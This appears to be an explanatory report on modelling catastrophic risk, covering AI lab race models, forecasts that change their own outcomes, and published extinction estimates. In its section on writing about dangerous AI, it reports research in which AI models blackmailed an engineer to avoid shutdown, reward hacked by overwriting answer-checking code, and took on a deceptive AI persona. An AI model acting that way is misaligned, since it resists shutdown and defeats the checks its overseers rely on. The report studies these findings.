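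How much competition matters in Gan's model depends on the chance of catastrophe at full speed, which people disagree about. When Gan sets that chance at 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, removing 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. The prize for speed also accounts for less of the gap between racing and a common rule, at 44% compared with 65% in the high-risk case. Both shares are averages of two results, because the answer depends on whether Gan removes the prize before or after making each lab count all the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, labs in the model would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though those are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed.

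The 6% estimate depends on a rule that would make labs cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%, close to a complete halt, and keep it there for almost six years. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does. Under the more modest rule, with a delay of at most a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

Restraint by a single lab reduces the risk much less. If one lab adopts the 0.06% alone, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect, because the labs respond by racing faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk falls only to 54%.

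If the labs published every research finding immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan points out that real open-source releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign competitors.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a similar race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They find that firms race when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Each firm can be acting sensibly in its own interest, because dropping out would leave most of the danger in place and give a rival a better chance of winning.

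These models count only what the labs themselves stand to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses a related problem that lawyers call judgment-proofness, in which a firm that could never pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic accidents, which would give an insurer a reason to monitor the labs. In principle this could make labs take harm to the public into account, but they would still have an incentive to be first.

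### Can rivals restrain each other?

Each lab in Gan's model chooses its research share once and keeps to it, so no lab can respond when another speeds up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of what safety research can handle.

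Suppose, for example, a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep capabilities level with safety, that growth falls to 5%, but there is no danger.

If both firms race, each therefore grows by an extra 5 percentage points a year. If the hazard is below 5% a year, both are better off racing, and no agreement to stay level with safety forever would last. If the hazard is above 10% a year, racing regardless is no longer stable. A leading firm that drops to half speed gives up 10 points of growth but avoids a larger chance of losing everything, so it gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

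Between 5% and 10%, both racing and restraint can last. A firm does best to race if it expects its rival to race, but it will hold back if it expects its rival to hold back for as long as it does. With the same technology, profits and hazard, firms that race face a growing chance of disaster, while firms that hold back face none. Working out the odds therefore requires knowing what each firm expects the other to do, even when every payoff is known.

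A danger the firms consider low could alarm everyone else. In this example, both firms would accept a hazard of 4% a year, which adds up to a 33% chance of disaster in a decade, because they count only their own lost profits. Even when the hazard is high, the leader may prefer to keep going if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up is slow and dangerous.

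Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a new model, a fixed time after developing it. A firm can then race and build a lead before its rival finds out. With the growth figures above, a discount rate of 15% and a hazard of 7.5% a year, firms can sustain restraint if the delay is at most about six years. At a hazard of 5.5% a year, the limit is only about one year. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

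This seems to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that information increases the danger. The models differ in whether competitors can respond to what they learn. In their 2016 model, each team decides once how careful to be, so learning about its rivals only helps it judge how much caution to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the threat of that response keeps both firms slow. Real labs can respond to one another, so the newer model is more realistic on this point. However, it has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research.

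### Attackers who adapt

Rival labs share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but terrorists may want to cause one and can look for gaps in the defences before they act.

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk of bioterrorism with an event tree, a method that engineers also use for nuclear reactors. Analysts split an attack into steps, such as choosing a pathogen, obtaining it and releasing it, and assign a probability to each outcome at each step. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that kind of attack.

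The US National Research Council criticised this approach in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008). Terrorists, unlike a failing reactor valve, can observe a country's defences and pick whatever option suits their aims. The council wanted the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries, and advised against basing decisions on the assessment until its faults were fixed.

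For example, suppose that experts expect an attack and give a 70% chance that it will be in city A, where it would kill 1,000 people, and a 30% chance that it will be in city B, where it would kill 500. The expected number of deaths is 850. The government then protects city A so well that an attack there would kill only 100. If the 70% and 30% stay fixed, the expected number falls to 220. But attackers who notice the new defences will choose city B and kill 500. The defences save 350 lives on average, not the 630 that the event tree implies. (A river doesn't look for another valley when engineers build a dam.)

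In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), Brown and Cox argued that even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can give misleading probabilities, because attackers may know things the experts don't. Suppose experts correctly judge, from what they know, that a method of attack has a 20% chance of working. If the attackers can test it first and go ahead only if it works, every attack they carry out will succeed. Brown and Cox therefore recommended choosing defences that hold up under a range of beliefs the attackers might have.

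In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues argued that event trees have a place in analysing terrorism risk. A tree breaks a hard problem into parts that experts can judge, and the probability given to an attacker's choice expresses the defender's uncertainty about that choice. Models of a perfectly calculating enemy have weaknesses too, since the analyst has to assume what the attackers want, what they know and how well they reason. Ezell and colleagues doubted that any single method would be enough.

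The history of Aum Shinrikyo gives some support to each side. The cult turned to nerve gas after its biological weapons failed, and a tree with fixed probabilities misses that kind of switch. But the cult had also spent years on methods that didn't work, so a model of a perfectly calculating attacker would have predicted its choices badly too.

Experts' probabilities can be a reasonable guide to the danger under current defences, but they can't be used to compare new defences, because each new defence changes what attackers are likely to do. The change doesn't always favour the attackers, since some may give up if every attractive target becomes too hard to attack.

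### The decisions of 2026

Developers made several choices in 2026 that bear on the race models. The best fit is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports. In September, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support.

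Both Gan's model and the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's would lead us to expect that a lab won't promise to stop alone but would welcome a slowdown by everyone. A company might also behave this way because it wanted to look responsible without giving anything up, or because it hoped regulation would keep out newcomers, as some critics of government intervention have warned. We can't tell from public statements which explanation applies, because a lab gives up nothing by supporting a common rule until the rule exists.

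OpenAI slowed down alone, which at first looks like evidence against the models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported that the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) described a second pause, in which the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that the company had also abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short of its standards in alignment tests.

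Pauses this short barely reduce a lab's chance of winning a race. In Gan's model, each month of delay worsens a lab's odds against a rival by about 7%. If a lab starts level with two others and loses 11 days, its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to 32.7%, so the pauses don't show that a lab would accept a year's delay. Shelving a release also doesn't necessarily slow research, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

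The pauses do show that the hazard responds to events inside a company. An early September estimate of the risk from OpenAI's training that assumed the programme would continue as before would have been out of date within weeks, when the company halted it. The September pause also exposes a weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's treatment of secrecy. That part of their model assumes that only deployed systems create danger, but the AI system that prompted the pause was still in research. If hidden systems can do harm before release, rivals and governments have even more reason to want to see them.

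The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the nearest thing so far to a common rule. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls on their models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

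Gan's model therefore predicts that the accord won't slow the race, and that writing the same four layers into law wouldn't either. Audits could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, although labs in the model offset part of that gain by racing faster. The accord is little more than two months old, and testing the prediction would require knowing how the labs divided their computing power between research and customers before and after they signed. Even then, a lab that slowed down might have done so because of the accord, a lawsuit or a frightening test result, and there is no comparable AI industry without an accord to help separate these causes.

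## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome?

When NASA put the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth at 3.1%, it meant the chance if nobody intervened. If the figure had kept rising, governments might have tried to deflect the asteroid. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of the asteroid Didymos, and shortened the time the moon takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. If astronomers announced a 90% chance of an impact, and governments responded with a deflection mission that had an 80% chance of success, the announcement would have lowered the chance of an impact to 18%.

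A reflexive forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. This causes little trouble for asteroid forecasts, because everyone knows that the odds assume no one deflects the asteroid. A single figure for the chance of nuclear war or an AI catastrophe is harder to interpret, because it may or may not account for how people will respond to it.

### The risk from deflection itself

Anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Sagan and Ostro raised this problem in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994). In a longer article that year, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, they judged the technology more dangerous than the asteroids. According to *Paradoxes of planetary defence* in the London Review of Books, their most troubling point is that learning to deflect asteroids could make an impact more likely.

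The natural risk is so small that a system for deflecting asteroids could do more harm than good. Given the surveys of recent decades, the chance that an asteroid wider than 1 km will hit the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 100,000. Even a perfect system could remove only that risk, so it would do net harm if it created a 1 in 50,000 chance of someone causing such an impact by accident or on purpose. It also could not stop an asteroid that nobody found in time.

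Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid, which some people in the Cold War called "Ivan's Hammer" when they imagined it as a weapon, would be a strange weapon to choose. A push in almost any direction can make an asteroid miss the Earth, but making one hit requires great precision and probably years of waiting, while other countries could see it through their telescopes. A state with that ability would very likely have nuclear missiles already. Even so, once people can move asteroids, the risk of an impact depends partly on what they choose to do.

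### Can a public forecast be right?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts his argument that any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. He thought this set forecasts of social events apart from forecasts of natural ones. The sociologist Robert Merton later described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his best-known example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is about to fail, and the bank fails because they rush to withdraw their money.

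In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had overstated his case. Let R(f) be the probability of the event after forecasters announce a probability of f. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f = R(f). Because probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, R(f) − f can't be negative when f is 0% or positive when f is 100%. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the resulting probability, then R(f) − f must equal zero for at least one f, and that forecast is self-consistent.

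Suppose a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and people respond to a forecast f with precautions that reduce the risk by f/2. The risk is then R(f) = 30% − f/2. If forecasters announce 30%, the risk falls to 15%, and they appear to have exaggerated. If they correct the figure to 15%, people relax and the risk rises to 22.5%. Announcing 22.5% brings it to 18.75%. Each correction halves the distance to 20%, the self-consistent forecast, since 30 − 20/2 = 20.

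Corrections don't always settle down like this. If precautions reduce the risk by one and a half times the announced figure, down to a minimum of zero, the self-consistent forecast is 12%. But forecasters who start at 10% and keep correcting themselves will announce 15%, then 7.5%, then 18.75%, and eventually alternate between 0% and 30%. A similar condition applies in performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions that influence their own targets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which guarantees that a model repeatedly retrained on new data will settle down if the data respond weakly enough to its predictions.

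A self-consistent forecast needn't be the best one to publish. In the first example, announcing 20% leaves the risk at 20%, while announcing 60% would eliminate it. Someone who cares more about preventing the catastrophe than about being right has a reason to exaggerate, for as long as people believe the forecasts. (If they learn to discount them, R itself changes.)

There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors hear a figure below 50%, and a 95% chance if they hear a higher one. A forecast of either 5% or 95% would be correct once announced. Fudenberg and Koh's example of two firms is similar, because each firm races or holds back depending on what it expects the other to do. A forecaster with a perfect record of accuracy could therefore still have done harm, for example by announcing 95% when 5% would also have been correct.

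### When no single number is right

The 1954 result requires the risk to change continuously with the forecast, but governments often act only when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose they act only on forecasts above 10%, and acting cuts the risk from 30% to 2%. Any forecast above 10% then leads to a risk of 2%, and any forecast of 10% or less leads to a risk of 30%, so no forecast can be correct.

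A self-consistent forecast exists again if the threshold for action is uncertain. Suppose the chance that governments act rises evenly from 0% at a forecast of 5% to 100% at a forecast of 15%. The self-consistent forecast is then about 11.6%, which is the average of a 66% chance of facing a 2% risk and a 34% chance of facing a 30% risk. This forecast is correct but of little use to a minister deciding whether to act, who needs to know that the risk is 2% if governments act and 30% if they don't.

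In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) offers another solution, randomising the forecast, which works even when people's reactions change abruptly. In the threshold example, a forecaster might announce a figure just above 10% five times in seven and one just below it otherwise. The risk would then average 10%, which matches the announcements. Perdomo proves that forecasters can find such rules efficiently from data without knowing how people will react. He also proves that the resulting forecasts can match outcomes on average while explaining none of the variation in them. The method needs many similar cases to learn from, which are available to a hospital predicting heart disease but not to someone forecasting existential catastrophes.

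Forecasters can also choose to predict only the near future. During the pandemic, a project that forecast COVID-19 in Germany and Poland kept to short horizons, over which new public health measures would have little time to affect the numbers. This approach doesn't help with risks that people need years to reduce.

### One forecast for each course of action

The threshold problem disappears if forecasters publish two conditional estimates, such as a 30% risk if governments do nothing and a 2% risk if they act. If governments then act, the risk is 2%, as forecast. The 30% estimate is also correct, although it will never be tested. Climate scientists already publish conditional estimates when they project temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution.

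Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show when this remedy is guaranteed to work. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action. It may change what governments decide to do, but once they have decided, publishing a different forecast must not change the risk. They prove that if we know only which factors can influence which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. If the condition fails, a correct forecast may still exist in a particular case, but people could also react in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong.

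It can easily fail. Suppose the forecast of 2% with government action reassures the public so much that they drop their own precautions, and the risk with action rises to 6%. Or suppose a published assessment of bioterrorism shows attackers which defences are weakest. In both cases the forecast reaches the outcome by a second route. Forecasters can repair this by treating the public's precautions or the attackers' choice of target as part of the "action", and giving a separate number for each combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Three groups with four options each already require 64 forecasts. (How to get such numbers from real experts is a practical problem, and a later section takes it up.)

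Past risks with and without action can also mislead, because governments may act only when the risk is already high. Suppose the risk without action is 40% in tense years and 4% in calm ones, that action halves it, and that governments act only in tense years. The recorded risk will be 20% in years with action and 4% in years without. Both figures are accurate, but a reader who compared them to judge the effect of action would conclude that it makes the risk five times higher. Anyone using conditional estimates to choose a policy needs to compare the risk with and without action under the same conditions.

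### Why honest forecasts may not pay

Even where correct conditional estimates exist, forecasters may have a reason not to give them. Forecasting tournaments often reward accuracy using the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For an event that forecasters can't influence, this is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that they minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe.

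Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a forecaster expects a lower penalty for lying than for being honest. A decision-maker has two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance, and will choose whichever the forecaster rates higher. An honest forecaster gets the first option chosen and expects a penalty of 0.25, because a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. A forecaster who falsely puts the first option at 20% gets the second one chosen and expects a penalty of only 0.19. The lie halves the chance of success, and it goes undetected because nobody tries the first option.

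The same incentive can favour safety. In the threshold example, a forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 if governments do nothing and 0.02 if they act, so the forecaster has a reason to make sure they act. But putting the risk of doing nothing at 90% instead of 30% would add nothing to the forecaster's penalty, and governments might then spend far too much.

Chan (2022) shows a similar effect for single-number forecasts in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. Suppose the true probability moves a quarter of the way towards whatever the expert announces, as it might for inflation. An expert who believes the chance is 30%, and is graded by the Brier score, does best by announcing 20%, which lowers the chance to 27.5% and makes the event easier to predict. If the expert believes the chance is 10%, the best announcement is zero. When extreme forecasts instead push the outcome back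 towards 50%, experts are tempted to make their forecasts less extreme. Chan considers audits that fine experts for misreporting, and finds that under any strictly proper scoring rule they reduce the distortion but don't remove it. A fixed salary combined with audits would work in the model, provided that the auditor can tell what the expert believed.

Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule solves the problem for conditional forecasts in general, and propose two alternatives. The first is to pay the forecaster mainly according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus has to be too small to make a worse option attractive, so whoever sets it must know roughly how much the options differ. The second is to base the score only on an estimate of the forecast's error. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected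 Brier penalty is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures error, while the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Including the second term in the score tempts forecasters to steer people towards predictable options.

That estimate requires at least two observed outcomes for each action that anyone takes, so it can't be made for a catastrophe that would happen only once. Paying by results also wouldn't work if the result were extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. So for existential risks, nobody can rely on scores to make forecasters report their conditional estimates honestly, and readers have to judge the reasoning behind those estimates.

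### Warnings about AI

People often say that forecasts of AI catastrophe have already both increased and reduced the danger. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Six months later, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test advanced models. The timing suggests a connection, but ChatGPT had become very popular that year, and governments might have acted without the statement.

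Most of the evidence for the opposite effect, self-fulfilling forecasts, is also anecdotal. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, had played a critical role in the decision to start the company. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, a forum discussion, collects further cases. One contributor thinks that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays that predicted very capable AI within a few years, "probably caused" Project Stargate to some extent. Stargate is a plan for enormous American data centres, announced at the White House in January 2025. The discussion also quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who says that several leading AI companies were significantly influenced by the blogger Scott Alexander, whose best-known essay is about destructive competition.

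None of this measures the essays' effect. Companies had strong commercial reasons to build data centres regardless of what anyone wrote, and we can't observe what would have happened without the essays. People who write about AI risk may also overestimate how much their writing matters.

The best-documented case is a narrower one, in which the developer itself says that it acted on a warning. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models from several companies sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in a fictional story to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then changed its safety training. The company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on made-up dilemmas similar to the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike those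 in its training. The danger that the tests were meant to reveal had therefore fallen by less than the test results suggested.

### Can writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

AI-risk forecasts might affect the outcome through training data, because language models learn from text that includes writing about AI. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner suggested that a model trained to predict articles about AI systems with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself, and called for experiments.

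Published AI research had probably changed a model's behaviour by May 2025. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, an early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's research papers, probably because it had trained on transcripts published with the paper. Further training mostly removed the behaviour. Anthropic began adding machine-readable markers to such transcripts so that developers could leave them out of future training data.

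Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. In a controlled test, Hu, Wright and colleagues (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025) trained models on made-up documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In their largest model, these documents raised the rate from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that described Claude as never reward hacking lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training then removed nearly all of the most harmful behaviour, such as overwriting the code that checks the model's answers, but small increases in milder reward hacking remained.

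The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems turn against people, so it had a stake in whether such stories make AI behave worse. Its post *Against misalignment as self-fulfilling* argues that the later stages of training, in which developers reward good answers and successful work, matter much more than the internet text that comes first. The post adds that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that developers could filter their data if the effect proved serious. It also says that if stories about bad AI make AI worse, stories about good AI should make it better. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the post, thought at the time that this last point was a joke, but *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* records that he later announced a $5,000 grant for a project to produce several thousand AI-written novels about AI going well.

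Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both halves of that idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a small language model almost from scratch, changing only the text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them harmful, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They wrote the extra documents to match one set of scenarios and held back a second set to see whether any effect carried over.

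| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary internet text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents made up about 1% of the training text, far more than any single forecast could. Even so, the documents about bad behaviour had a modest effect on the matched questions and none on the others. After the later stages of training, the version trained on them chose harmful options less often than the version trained on ordinary text. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger and more lasting effect. When instructed to be helpful and harmless, the version trained on them chose the harmful option 9% of the time after all its training, compared with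 34% for the ordinary version.

Removing the discussion of AI reduced harmful choices, which suggests that ordinary text about AI has some influence. But the filter removed science fiction, news and general talk about AI along with warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the influence came from forecasts of risk. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and answering a question with two options is very different from acting independently over many steps.

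In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on the same documents and then trained it to reason through problems. On questions like those in the original study, the documents had the expected effects, but smaller ones. In more realistic conversations, models behaved about as well after training on documents about bad AI as after training on documents about good AI, and both groups behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither. On tasks the models had to carry out, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. OpenAI suggests that documents about either kind of AI may simply have made questions of good behaviour more prominent.

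Anthropic's results are more favourable to Turner's hypothesis. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the blackmail came largely from a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. In a dramatic story where it could take actions, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned from earlier text, probably science fiction. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and such improvements survived later training.

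That is good evidence that text can improve behaviour, but weaker evidence that text caused the problem, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. The evidence does count against the AI Futures Project's confidence in the later stages of training, because those stages can't cover every situation. A commenter on the group's post made much the same objection. The difference between the results at Anthropic and OpenAI could come from the documents, the models or the tests, and no published experiment has separated their effects.

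A model can also accept a claim without behaving as its developers hope. Training a model to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in its tasks, can make it misbehave more widely. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, to try to prevent this. The model endorsed the claim even under hostile questioning, but learning to reward hack still made it misbehave more widely. Putting a similar message in the model's instructions during training worked much better.

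Present evidence suggests that training on writing about dangerous AI can make models behave worse under some conditions, but the effect is usually small and later training often removes it. Nobody has shown that published forecasts of AI catastrophe have made a widely used model more dangerous. The possibility still matters for conditional estimates, because a forecast that enters the training data can affect the risk without changing any government's or company's policy. Developers can largely prevent this by filtering their data, and Anthropic's markers are meant to help them do so. The effect of forecasts on investors, governments and rival companies may well be larger, but no one has found a way to test it experimentally.

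## What do published estimates of human-made extinction risk rest on?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one from natural hazards at about 1 in 10,000. The two figures appear in the same table, but he reached them in very different ways, as he explained in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020).

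| Source of catastrophe | Chance in the next 100 years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| All natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | Our species' survival and the science of each hazard |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | The survival record, adjusted by judgement for modern life |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate science, then judgement |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
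| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement about what people might build and release |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Two judgements multiplied together |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Total | 1 in 6 | |

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the figures in the table are his own subjective estimates, and that the science in the rest of the book wouldn't force a reader to accept them. Even the natural figures depend partly on judgement. Nearly all of the natural total comes from supereruptions, at 1 in 10,000, and nobody has measured what fraction of supereruptions would be existential catastrophes. Ord's figure implies a fraction of about 1 in 60 if supereruptions happen every 17,000 years, as Rougier and colleagues estimate, or about 1 in 13 if they happen every 78,000 years, as Papale's rate implies.

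Our species' long survival limits how wrong the estimate of total natural extinction risk can be, but no similar record limits the estimates of human-made risk. For AI, Ord gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity will then lose control of its future. Multiplying these gives 10%, but neither number is based on how often such events have happened.

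He estimates that the extinction risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the risk from natural ones, and gives intent as the reason. A natural pathogen evolves to kill its host only so far as that helps it spread, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult could be trying to kill as many people as possible. He thinks research that makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them adds less to the extinction risk, because the results are still fairly similar to wild strains. Intent is a good reason to expect a higher risk, but it doesn't establish whether the risk should be 10 times higher or 300 times.

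The estimate for unforeseen risks is over 300 times the natural total, and by definition it cannot be based on past cases. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post that reproduces the table, also raises the question of whether "unaligned AI" covers only AI that seizes power or includes obedient AI controlled by a tyrant and a slow handover of decisions to machines.

Ord says in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Assuming the risks are independent, the total would be about 6% if every human-made estimate were three times too high, and about 47% if every one were three times too low. The forum post describes even a factor of 3 as surprisingly precise for this subject.

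### Allowing for a response

Ord assumed that people would do something about these dangers when he estimated the risk at 1 in 6. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, and that a determined effort could remove nearly all of the risk. The table therefore reflects forecasts of both politics and technology.

Readers can't work out that forecast from Ord's 1 in 6 estimate. Suppose the risk is 1 in 3 without a response and zero with a full one. A total risk of 1 in 6 would fit either an even chance of a full response or none, or a partial response that is certain to happen and halves the risk. A government deciding how much to do would want to know which Ord assumed.

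He preferred to include the response because "business as usual" is hard to define, especially for AI. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a good product. Climate scientists can at least imagine a world that makes no effort to cut emissions, but one can barely imagine an AI industry that makes no effort to control its products.

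Ord reviewed the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, first because emissions were heading for the lower middle of the range scientists had considered, partly because people had acted. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the worst outcomes less likely. Ord points out that people reduced the danger by cutting emissions, whereas the research showed that it had been smaller all along.

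He thought nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn. He thought the race between large companies had increased AI risk, new government attention had reduced it, and the shift to language models had had mixed effects. Some changes had also raised pandemic risk, while others had lowered it.

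Despite all this, Ord gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. Such rounding is reasonable for estimates this rough, but it meant that the published table did not change after a major war in Europe and the arrival of ChatGPT. The table is therefore of little use for tracking whether the danger is growing.

### The persuasion tournament

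From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered estimates from 169 people in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts. They refined their forecasts and reasoning in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on distant questions participants earned points for predicting what the others would forecast.

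Hadshar and the institute report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Ord's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 2 |
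| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 1.4 |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 330 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 26 |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 17 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. If an AI took permanent control and kept people alive, Ord would count that as an existential catastrophe and the tournament would not. (The figure for engineered pathogens also comes from a single survey after the tournament, without the team discussions.)

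Ord and the superforecasters both put AI above nuclear war and nuclear war above natural hazards, but Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' is about five times theirs. Hadshar's statement that they agree on how the risks compare with one another is therefore only loosely true. Their estimates for nuclear war are close, probably because both believe some people would survive one. Ord says there is no known scientific pathway from a war with present arsenals to extinction, and the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity was more than 50 times as likely as a nuclear extinction.

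Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for the whole group. But the top fifth was only five people, and being good at predicting what a group believes doesn't show that someone can judge whether the group is right.

### The reasons forecasters gave

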